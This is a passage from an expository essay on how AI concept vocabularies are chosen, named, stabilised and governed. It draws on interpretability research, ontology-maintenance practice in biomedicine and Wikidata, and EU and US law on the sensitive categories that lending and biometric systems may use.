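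The patterns had numbers instead of names. When the researchers removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the picture matched pattern 1985 much less closely, so that pattern probably stands for saw blades. But ImageNet's makers had already decided which categories the original network should distinguish. Training rewarded the network for telling many breeds of dog apart, and gave it little reason to distinguish things within the same ImageNet category.

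In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to find a shorter vocabulary. They first trained an ordinary model, the teacher, to do the task. A readable model then learned to match the teacher using features from a sparse autoencoder, starting with very few. In each round, software found the examples where the two models differed most, identified parts of the input that only the teacher relied on, and added the feature that best explained the difference. The readable models came close to the teachers' accuracy with far fewer concepts than earlier methods needed. But a vocabulary chosen this way reflects what the teacher relies on. If a bank's teacher model had learned from past decisions to penalise people from the southern district, the procedure would tend to add a feature that tracks the district. An auditor might welcome being able to see that feature, but it would still affect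 the readable model's decisions.

Steerling-8B combines a written list with about 100,000 discovered concepts. During training, the developers calculate what the discovered concepts should add up to at each position in a text:

target = internal state − known concepts,

where the known part uses the correct labels. A further penalty discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the known ones contain. The written list therefore shapes the discovered concepts too. If Guide Labs had left "Dessert" off the list, the discovered concepts would have had to account for desserts.

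### How a discovered concept gets its name

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) sets out a simple procedure:

1. Software takes the concept's direction and calculates how well it matches every word or piece of a word that the model can produce.
2. It lists the best matches.
3. If these have a recognisable theme, the concept gets a label that describes it.
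4. A language model reads the words and the label, and scores the concept from 0 to 10 for how crisp, useful and controversial it is.

Guide Labs found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, for typing errors and for broken characters. Nobody's opinion affects the first two steps, but opinion does affect the choice of label. Australians and Indians also write "colour", "favour" and "centre". If those words were a concept's best matches, Australians and Indians might not want it labelled "British spelling", even though that name seems obvious. A French speaker couldn't tell from a label like "second-person pronouns" whether the concept separates the familiar *tu* from the polite *vous*.

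The scores in the last step may not catch weak concepts. Guide Labs calculated a measure of coherence from the model's own numbers, and known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, while discovered ones mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30. But the language model rated both kinds about equally crisp, at 7 to 8. It also rated nearly all of them uncontroversial, though that is one language model's opinion of what people would object to.

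Other researchers also use language models to write the labels. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) prints the instructions given to one such model. The model receives pieces of words (tokens) that produce similar internal states, along with the words likely to follow them. It has to write a label of two to six words "naming what these tokens have in common", which presupposes that they have something in common.

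Stammer and colleagues suggest using automated tools to propose names for the concepts, then having a person check them. Some of these tools edit images to test whether a concept depends on, for example, an object's colour or its shape. A person who knows the subject may also notice that a well-named concept is helping the model for a bad reason, such as a coincidence in the training data. One person can feasibly check the few dozen concepts that their method selects, but checking Steerling-8B's discovered concepts at one minute each would take most of a working year.

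### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, and that people need new words for the differences. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment its own word, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

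Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything in the words they already have, but point out how awkward this would be. Someone with no word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

They also showed how to teach a model a new word. They added the word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples were pairs of answers, one that showed the intended concept and one that did not. The word's meaning therefore came entirely from these examples.

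One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. When asked in ordinary English for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000, Gemma never kept to the limits on the test questions. It did so much more often when the new word replaced "ensure". Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma almost always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right one after 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

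These experiments taught human concepts to a machine. Another tried to learn a concept from the machine, which is closer to what discovered concepts require. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good", as defined by this word, Gemma wrote an elaborate one. Asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the word revealed something about its standards, but the effect was modest. On average, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good" ones and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones.

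Asking a model to explain its new words can help, but can also produce odd results. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a larger Google model, also gave much shorter answers. An English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "be brief". The researchers could discover this meaning only because they put each suggested synonym back into a prompt and measured its effect. Longer explanations in the model's own words worked better, and on average reproduced most of the trained words' effect.

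### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal states for concepts that human players lacked.

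They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it considered worse. For each comparison, they looked for a direction c that satisfied

c · z⁺ ≥ c · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the internal state along the preferred sequence and z⁻ the state along a worse one. The direction therefore stands for something that the better plan has more of. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible.

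To test whether each direction could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This ruled out 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

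| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people are a very small sample. The solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help separate these explanations.

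The grandmasters never saw names for the concepts. The researchers found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying, and described one as roughly about manoeuvres that span the board. People can evidently learn something from an unnamed concept, at least if they are world champions with time to study examples.

Unlike most uses of AI, chess also has an agreed definition of winning, so a concept that wins games is a good one even if it seems strange. Lending has no such agreed standard, and a concept that predicts past loan decisions may only reflect the clerks' prejudices.

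### Do the same concepts come back?

If concepts came from the data rather than anyone's choices, training again on the same data should produce the same concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two autoencoders had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

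In Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between autoencoders. For a much smaller model and autoencoder, 42% were shared, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in just one. Some features that didn't recur were easy to understand. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

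Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoders' reconstructions of the model's internal states far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of spelling or to punctuation.

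The unstable features were not pure noise. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the model's internal states in each run, but each run divided that region differently. This consistency helps a researcher who wants to know what the region contains, but is less useful to someone who objects to where the boundary of a particular concept falls.

People's choices affect how stable the features are. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the model's internal states less accurately. They also found that pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred most improved stability without reducing accuracy. Before any concept emerges, a developer has to decide which of these qualities matters most.

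A convincing name doesn't show that a concept is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of its features recurred, but many still scored well on an automated test of how accurately a feature's description predicts when it is active.

These studies retrained the autoencoder but not the language model. Steerling-8B computes with its discovered concepts, so we know which set it uses. But a second training run might produce a different set, and Shani lists tests of this kind for concept bottlenecks among the field's unsolved problems. If the concepts change, an auditor who spent months finding out what concept 74,213 does may have to start again with the next version.

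### Objecting to a number

Even a stable concept can reflect people's judgements, because people wrote the text the model learned from. Steerling-8B's concept for typing errors is worth testing for this. If the writers and editors of the model's training text treated dialect spellings as mistakes, the concept may respond to those spellings too. The dialect's speakers would then be no better off than if a developer had decided that their spellings were errors.

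Suppose a bank tells an applicant that concept 74,213 lowered their score by 0.8. The applicant can't dispute this without knowing what the concept means. If it were "heavy debt", they could produce bank statements or argue that a student loan shouldn't count. The bank may also say that it didn't choose the concept, though it chose the training data and decided to use the result.

Some challenges are still possible when a concept has no name. Campaigners could send the bank matched applications and show that people from one district do worse, without knowing which concept is responsible. They could also name the concept once they found out what it tracks, much as women in the 1970s found a name for sexual harassment. The method of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim might help, because it uses examples to give a new word its meaning, and members of a savings club could supply them. But all of this requires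 people to find out that the concept exists, and the applicants with the most at stake are unlikely to have the time or access to do so.

### Will good models end up with the same concepts?

Some researchers expect capable models to arrive at similar concepts however people train them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed one version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas, for example, contains countless molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects at a distance. Since summaries like these are useful to anyone, many different minds and machines should come to use them.

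In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal states grow more alike because they all approach the same statistical picture of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh's team tested it by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. For example, a model trained on photographs and another trained on text might both put cats nearer to dogs than to lorries.

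AlphaZero offers some support for the general idea. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts corresponded to patterns that formed in the network during training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have copied these concepts from one. But it had the same rules and the same goal as human players, and a lender and a borrower have much less in common.

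Researchers who study language and image models disagree about how much the models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, is more sceptical. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. After they corrected for chance similarity, larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours, but the trend towards overall similarity mostly disappeared, and the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were.

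Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself could have removed the trend. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can hide a real increase. Shi and colleagues conclude that overall convergence is still an open question, and point out that agreement about neighbours is weak evidence for the much stronger claim that models share a single representation.

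Models may agree for reasons other than the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models filled with random numbers were more similar to each other than trained ones were (0.864 against 0.612), so part of the resemblance must come from their shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics clustered together in three of the four models tested, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models had mostly learned which words appear together in similar training text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement may be coincidence.

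Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that machines will converge on human concepts. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, because people can't yet have concepts for what they don't know how to do.

If convergence turned out to be strong, it would help with some of these problems. Discovered concepts would survive retraining, auditors could use the same names for them, and a developer could show that a concept was not an accident of one training run. But convergence would not show that a concept was fair. American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so accurate models trained to predict that spending would all underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

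Agreement about which things are similar also wouldn't settle where one concept ends and the next begins. An Italian and an English speaker can agree on which shades are most alike and still disagree about whether *azzurro* is a kind of blue. Even if every model formed the same patterns, somebody would have to decide which ones needed separate names and which ones a bank could use.

### Shani's trade-off

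Under the heading "Whose concepts?", Shani writes that concepts from a human source are easier to read and to align with what people want, but limit what a model can discover. Those a model learns in its own training may capture patterns that people have missed, but may not match the way people think. She thinks the right balance depends on what the model is for, and leaves open whether larger models, further training or concepts that adapt over time would ease the trade-off.

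For a chess program, or a model that searches for new drugs, an unfamiliar concept could be the most valuable thing it produces, and experiments can show whether it works. A concept nobody can explain is a bigger problem for a lender, which has to give reasons to people who may want to dispute them. The lender could still use discovered concepts to look for gaps in its list of named ones. If an analyst noticed that a discovered concept was active mainly for members of savings clubs, the lender could add a named concept, collect proper examples of it, and keep the unnamed version out of its decisions. It would then have to agree with the clubs on what the new concept should cover, including whether six cousins who share a pot of money count as a savings club.

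## How do ontology engineers agree on a shared vocabulary and change it?

A lender and the savings clubs in its town could probably meet and agree on whether six cousins who share a pot of savings count as a club. Agreement is harder when thousands of organisations have to use the same term and most of them will never meet. Ontology engineers began working on this problem in the early 1990s, when researchers wanted AI programs built by different teams to exchange knowledge.

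*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gave the field its usual definition of an ontology, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some part of the world, adopted for a purpose, and the specification is a written version that other people can check and reuse. Gruber added that for a computer system, what exists is exactly what it can represent. If a bank's software has no term for savings clubs, for example, then in this sense they don't exist for the bank.

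Programs that share an ontology can work differently inside and hold different facts, as long as their programmers use the shared terms consistently. Gruber did not try to explain how groups agree on the terms. Engineers have since developed methods for this, and the organisations that maintain large vocabularies have developed procedures.

### From questions to rules

Many engineers begin with competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox developed this method at the University of Toronto in the 1990s. A bank might ask which applicants have completed a full round of payments in a savings club, or whether one person can belong to two clubs. If the ontology can't express an answer, it lacks a term, and engineers can leave out any proposed term that doesn't help with any of the questions. Whoever writes the questions therefore has considerable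 influence over the vocabulary. A club member might ask how the bank treats a payment that the club agreed to postpone, a question the bank may not think of.

Engineers then define each term, usually by naming a broader kind of thing and stating how this kind differs from others within it. The definition "A savings club is a group of people who pay regularly into a common pot and take turns drawing from it" includes the six cousins. If the bank wants to exclude them, it has to add a condition, such as requiring members from at least two households, and the clubs can object to it.

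Most ontology software does not interpret these sentences, so engineers also write logical rules. The most common is subsumption, which has the form "every A is a B". A narrower term inherits every rule about the broader one, so a careless rule can have odd results. If one engineer declares that every savings club is a lender, and another that every lender holds a licence, the software will infer that the six cousins hold a licence. A disjointness rule has the form "nothing is both A and B". With a rule that nothing is both a club and a person, the software can flag an entry that one clerk has classed as a club and another as a person.

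### Two rules that some patients break

A hospital's ontology might contain these rules:

every patient is male or female (the categories are exhaustive)

no patient is both male and female (the categories are disjoint)

They look like plain logic, but some patients' records contradict them.

| Patient's record | Result |
|---|---|
| Male in one clinic's file, female in another's | Contradiction |
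| Intersex, and entered as neither male nor female | Contradiction |
| Nothing entered | The software infers "male or female" without knowing which, and a form with a compulsory field won't save |
| Female, with a prostate, where another rule makes everyone with a prostate male | Contradiction |

In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so reasoning software reports an error and can't give useful answers until somebody removes one of the conflicting statements. A clerk can usually edit a patient's file but not the ontology, so is likely to change the file to fit the ontology's rules. The hospital's statistics will then show that every patient was male or female, which seems to confirm the rules.

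The rules can help catch errors in medical records. If one file describes a patient as both male and female, somebody may have merged two people's records, and a doctor could give the wrong drug. A hospital can keep some of this protection by recording legal sex, gender identity and organs separately. It can then invite everyone with a prostate for prostate checks, whatever their legal sex. But staff have more to fill in, and patients have to disclose more.

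A concept model can contain the same rules without anyone writing them down. Steerling-8B scores each concept separately, so two concepts can both be strong or both weak. Many classifiers instead make the scores within a group add up to 1. If the group is "male" and "female", the model treats the two categories as alternatives that cover every case. An intersex patient might score 0.5 on each, which a reader would take to mean the model was unsure.

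### Should an ontology describe reality or its users' concepts?

Engineers also disagree about what the terms should stand for. Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism* (2010), argue that a scientific ontology should represent reality as science describes it, and that its terms should refer to types, repeatable features of the world such as electrons, planets and deaths. They contrast these with arbitrary collections, such as "organism belonging to the King of Spain" or things that are either a fly or a music box.

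Smith and Ceusters want developers to ask whether each term refers to something that science has found, mainly for a practical reason. People can combine concepts endlessly. From "nausea" and "vomiting" they can make "nausea or vomiting", "nausea without vomiting" and so on, and each group will pick different combinations, until nobody can merge the groups' data. Asking whether a term refers to something real should lead to fewer and more compatible ontologies. Smith and Ceusters propose a small set of reference ontologies for settled science, with separate application ontologies for provisional or specialised needs. They compare this to the International System of Units.

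Gary Merrill, a researcher at North Carolina State University, had criticised the approach earlier that year. He agreed that many older medical vocabularies were badly made and that some of the proposed remedies were good, but argued that none of them depended on realism, because engineers could avoid vague and overlapping terms without believing in types. Smith and Ceusters replied that Merrill had found no actual errors in their ontologies. They also described realism as a method that people who doubt that types exist can follow, by treating statements about types as statements about how scientists use words. Merrill responded in a second paper, arguing that the position was incoherent.

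The reply undercuts much of the philosophical claim, since a method that works whether or not types exist isn't evidence that they do. Smith and Ceusters also accept that no simple test identifies a type, and that the scientists in each field settle the question as their terminology develops, so in practice their method gives those scientists authority over the terms. This suits genes but is less help with "stable income" or "qualified candidate", because no science has settled what these are. Smith and Ceusters say that scientists can debate whether "race" names a type or only a collection of people, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs the category either way.

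One technique from ontology engineering would still be useful. It allows a term that doesn't name a type if its definition uses a term that does. For example, "thing that has been measured" becomes "thing that has served as the target of an act of measurement". Similarly, "risky borrower" would become "borrower to whom a lender has assigned a high risk", and a reader could ask which lender.

The international standard ISO/IEC 21838 now includes ontologies from both traditions. Basic Formal Ontology, which Smith helped create, became part of it in 2021. This ontology is a short list of very general categories that separates things that persist, such as a heart, from processes, such as a heartbeat. In 2023 the standards bodies added DOLCE, whose makers based its categories on language and common sense.

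### Who can change a shared vocabulary

Gruber's unanswered question about consensus matters most when someone wants to change a term that others already use. Five large projects handle this in different ways. The Gene Ontology describes what genes do, and the OBO Foundry is a collection of biological and medical ontologies that follow common principles. SNOMED CT supplies terms for patients' records. Countries count illnesses and deaths using the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Classification of Diseases, which is now in its 11th revision (ICD-11). Wikidata is a general database that volunteers edit.

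| Vocabulary | Who may propose a change | Who decides | What happens to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | Curators and other biologists | A small team of developers | Retired terms link to a replacement where one exists, and curators review the records that used them |
| OBO Foundry | Anyone may submit an ontology or request a term | A committee admits ontologies, and each ontology's developers decide on its terms | Retired identifiers stay reserved |
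| SNOMED CT | National centres and other authorised users | Staff, with a right of appeal | Retired concepts keep a reason and often a link to a successor |
| ICD-11 | Anyone who registers | WHO, through expert committees | Old records keep their codes, and comparison tools link the versions |
| Wikidata | Almost anyone | Editors, by discussion | Past versions stay visible, and merged entries redirect |

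#### Retiring a tenth of the Gene Ontology

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ontology had 39,906 terms in July 2025. Since November 2022, its developers had added 768 and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. For years they had added terms whenever curators, who read papers and record what each gene does, found a result that existing terms didn't cover. This produced many near-duplicates. Developers now spend more time reviewing whole branches with specialists and removing redundant or imprecise terms.

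Linking a retired term to its replacement is often not enough to update the old records. When the developers retired "methylated histone binding" and related terms, curators had to review more than 2,000 records by hand. Histones are proteins that package DNA, and the old terms recorded that something bound to them but not what the binding did. The new terms separate proteins that add chemical marks to histones from those that read or remove the marks, so curators had to work out which description was right for each gene. The same analysis can give different results with two releases of the ontology, so Aleksander and colleagues tell researchers to always cite the release they used.

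The project has also tried using language models to write terms. In one evaluation, a model produced some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. This is another reason for specialists to check Guide Labs' concept names. The developers of the Gene Ontology have since deployed an AI agent that researches and drafts terms, with separate software to check its changes. They are evaluating how well the agent works.

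The OBO Foundry, which includes the Gene Ontology, asks its members to publish under an open licence, define each term, name a contact person and work with the other projects. It also asks them to keep the meaning of each identifier stable. If a change would alter what a term refers to, the developers should retire the term and create a new one, so that the meaning of old records doesn't change unnoticed.

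#### One country, one vote

National governments have the most direct control over SNOMED CT. SNOMED International, which owns it, had 54 members in September 2026 (*Members*), each a government agency or a government-endorsed body. Under the rules in its *New Member Information Pack*, every member has one vote in the General Assembly, so Lithuania's vote counts as much as that of the United States. The Assembly decides on budget and strategy, while staff decide on individual terms.

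SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 active concepts, and the rules for requesting changes keep the workload manageable. SNOMED International's *CRS Guide* limits each country to 150 requests of the same type in six months. Each request must serve a use that matters internationally and cite a recent authoritative source, such as a scientific journal. Wikipedia and patient leaflets don't count. These rules keep out errors and local oddities, though countries can add local terms in their own extensions. But a patient who objects to a term has to persuade a national centre to take up the objection, then find support for it in professional literature.

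Staff must also give a reason for retiring a concept, and the reason determines what happens to old records. According to SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, a duplicate points to exactly one successor, while an ambiguous concept points to its possible meanings. If nobody can work out what a concept meant, it has no successor. Concepts with names like "not elsewhere classified" point to the condition without that phrase. That makes sense for a patient's record, because the meaning of "elsewhere" depends on what else was on the list when somebody chose the code.

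#### Moving a diagnosis out of the mental disorders chapter

Anyone who registers on WHO's website can propose a change to ICD-11. Staff check that the proposal meets basic requirements. One committee considers whether it is medically sound, and another considers its effect on statistics. *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025), a newsletter from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports that the statistics committee considered 385 proposals in 2024. More than 150 succeeded, about twice as many as in earlier years.

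WHO maintains a large network of medical concepts, called the foundation, from which it derives the shorter code lists that countries use for statistics. *Revision process for the International statistical classification of diseases* explains that the foundation can change quickly while the code lists stay as stable as possible. Minor updates come every year. Changes that would affect the statistics, such as new categories, come only every five years, as Stanfill (2023) told an American advisory committee.

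ICD-11 itself made a change of this larger kind. The previous version listed "transsexualism" among mental disorders. A WHO working group concluded that this reflected ideas about sexual deviance from the 1940s, and that a new model should fit current evidence and respect transgender people's rights (bpb's *What is the ICD and what is it needed for?* reproduces its reasoning). The group recommended renaming the diagnosis "gender incongruence". ICD-11, released in June 2018, moved it to a chapter on sexual health, 45 years after American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their manual. WHO kept a diagnosis because many health systems won't pay for treatment without one.

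WHO's Lale Say told UN News (2019) that the agency now understood better that trans identities were not a mental health condition. ILGA-Europe's *World Health Organisation removes trans identities from mental disorder list* (2018), a statement from a campaign group, credited the change to more than a decade of activism. Both explanations can be true, since campaigners may have prompted experts to re-examine the evidence.

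The decision alone did not change anyone's records, because countries adopt ICD-11 at their own pace. AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #8* (2025) reports that France expects its hospitals to switch between 2028 and 2031. Until a country switches, its hospitals may keep recording a mental disorder. Afterwards, its figures for mental disorders may fall even though nobody's health has changed. To see how the data would shift, staff at a children's hospital in Melbourne coded 100 admissions under both versions (AIHW, 2024).

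#### Wikidata's warnings

Wikidata has well over 100 million entries, and almost anyone can add one or change how it is classified. But new kinds of statement, such as "place of burial", need a public discussion first. The site also has rules about which values make sense, but breaking one usually just produces a warning. If two sources disagree about someone's date of birth, editors can record both, cite a source for each and mark one as preferred. A hospital could similarly treat a conflict between "male" and "female" as something for a person to review.

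Wikidata's openness makes it easy to fill gaps, and a member of a savings club could add the club today. But volunteers often confuse "is an example of" with "is a kind of", and a mistake near the top of a hierarchy affects everything beneath it. Editors can usually undo a bad change in seconds, which is one reason Wikidata can let so many people edit.

### When a model has learned the old list

Splitting a concept is much harder in a trained model than in a database. Suppose a hospital decides to split "diabetes" into diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus, which are different diseases. In a database, the old term can point to both new ones, and staff can check each patient's file to see which applies. In a concept model, training has already combined examples of both diseases into one score, so separating them requires new labels and more training.

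Steerling-8B's developers labelled about 11 billion passages. Splitting a concept that fits only one passage in 10,000 would mean relabelling 1.1 million passages, whereas the Gene Ontology's curators reviewed about 2,000 records by hand. A model could do the relabelling, but people could check only a small sample. Adding a concept can take more work than splitting one, because its unlabelled examples could be anywhere in the 11 billion passages.

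A developer can delete a concept by removing its score, but the other weights keep the values that suited the old list. In the loan model with three concepts, deleting "long residence" lowers applicant C's total from 1.5 to 0.5, so the bank now refuses the loan. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) identifies two ways removal can fail. A model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may perform badly without it, as in the loan example, or the remaining concepts may keep some of the deleted one's influence, as in the example of the bank that deleted race.

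The remedy it proposes uses the model's own scores to estimate which training examples contain the unwanted concept. It then modifies and reweights the training data to discourage the model from relying on that concept, and retrains the model. The method doesn't require people to label the examples again, but it needs the original training data, so a hospital that has only downloaded the finished model can't use it.

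*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid full retraining by estimating where it would have led. In simplified form, the calculation is

new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the training loss once the deleted concept no longer counts, and H describes how that slope changes as the parameters change. A model without the concept has fewer parameters, so the old and new lists don't match in length. The method fills the gaps with zeros, makes the adjustment, and then removes the zeros.

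This can save a lot of time on a small model, but H has one entry for every pair of parameters. The loan model's three weights need nine entries. Eight billion parameters would need 64 billion billion, too many to store, so developers of a large language model would have to approximate H as well. The result is also only an estimate of the retrained model, and somebody still has to test whether the deleted concept's influence is gone.

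Engineers can add a concept with less work if they leave the rest of the model unchanged, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim did when they taught Gemma new words. This gives users a new way to ask for something, but it doesn't make the model's existing calculations pass through the new concept, and an auditor of a legible-by-design model needs them to.

Models can also preserve retired terms indirectly. Aleksander and colleagues mention rBio, a biology model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose training rewarded answers that agreed with the Gene Ontology. If the ontology's developers later retire a term, the term's effect on that training remains.

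Developers could apply several of these record-keeping practices to models with little effort. They could give each concept a permanent identifier that no later concept may reuse, publish the reason for every retirement, and ask auditors to cite the version of the model they tested. Like WHO, they could update a public list of proposed concepts frequently but change the concepts in the model only at major releases. This system would work poorly for discovered concepts if they change with each training run.

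A comparison like the Melbourne hospital's would be even easier with models. Before replacing one version of a model with another, a bank could run thousands of old applications through both and list every applicant whose assigned concepts or decision changed. Someone would then have to read a sample of those files, because the comparison can't show which version was right.

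## What does the law already say about the categories a system may use?

Governments forbid AI systems from sorting people by some categories, ask developers to test for others, and write official definitions of a few. A bank could therefore break the law by using a concept even if everyone affected had agreed to it. Most of these rules cover how a system treats people or what it produces, and only a few cover the concepts it works with.

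### Traits that a system may not read from a face

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans several ways of sorting people, including two that rely on biometric data such as a person's face, voice or way of walking. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use such data to work out someone's race, religion, philosophical or political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that use it to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, breaking them can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

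Lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to the Council of the European Union's text. They doubted the science behind emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also pointed out that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, show how narrow the bans are:

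| Banned | Outside these two bans |
|---|---|
| Inferring from a call-centre worker's voice that the worker is angry | Inferring the same about a customer |
| Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Counting how often a newsreader smiles |
| Checking staff for burnout | Detecting that a driver is tired |
| Inferring someone's race from their voice | Sorting people by skin or eye colour |
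| Inferring someone's religion from their face | Sorting people by clothing, such as a headscarf |

An employer can't avoid the emotion ban by renaming the concept, because the Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion. The distinction between race and skin colour is harder to defend, because a concept called "dark skin" could let a system do much of the harm that lawmakers wanted to prevent, though other discrimination laws would still apply. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

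The Commission says that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data. Steerling-8B's labels for tone and demographic groups describe text, so the bans don't cover them. The bans also don't cover a loan model that works from an application form.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left these two bans unchanged and, from 2 December 2026, also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It postponed the main duties for many "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to 2 December 2027. The EU presented the changes as a simplification that would not reduce protection, but the digital-rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package as a whole weakens the Act and encourages industry lobbying.

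### Measuring what a decision may not use

Other laws restrict sensitive categories wherever the information comes from. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data about race, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition can cover data that reveals such a trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which may indicate sexual orientation. A "savings club" concept might therefore be restricted too if it is a strong clue to ethnicity.

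In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. Its regulations generally bar lenders from asking about race or sex, but require mortgage lenders to ask so that regulators can look for discrimination.

The two requirements are in tension. The bank that deleted race from its model still approved about 73% of one group and 47% of the other. If it had also deleted race from all its records, its managers would see only that they approved 60% of applicants, and they could truthfully say they had no evidence of discrimination.

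Where lenders may not ask, analysts can estimate. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described a method that combines a person's surname and address. In simplified form, it calculates

P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 80% of people with a certain surname belong to the bank's second group, and one of them lives in the north, like 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the first group and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the second. The chance that this person belongs to the second group is therefore 0.08 out of 0.26, or about 31%. Such estimates can reveal a pattern across thousands of loans, but they are wrong about many individuals. The auditor is also using the same proxies that let the model discriminate.

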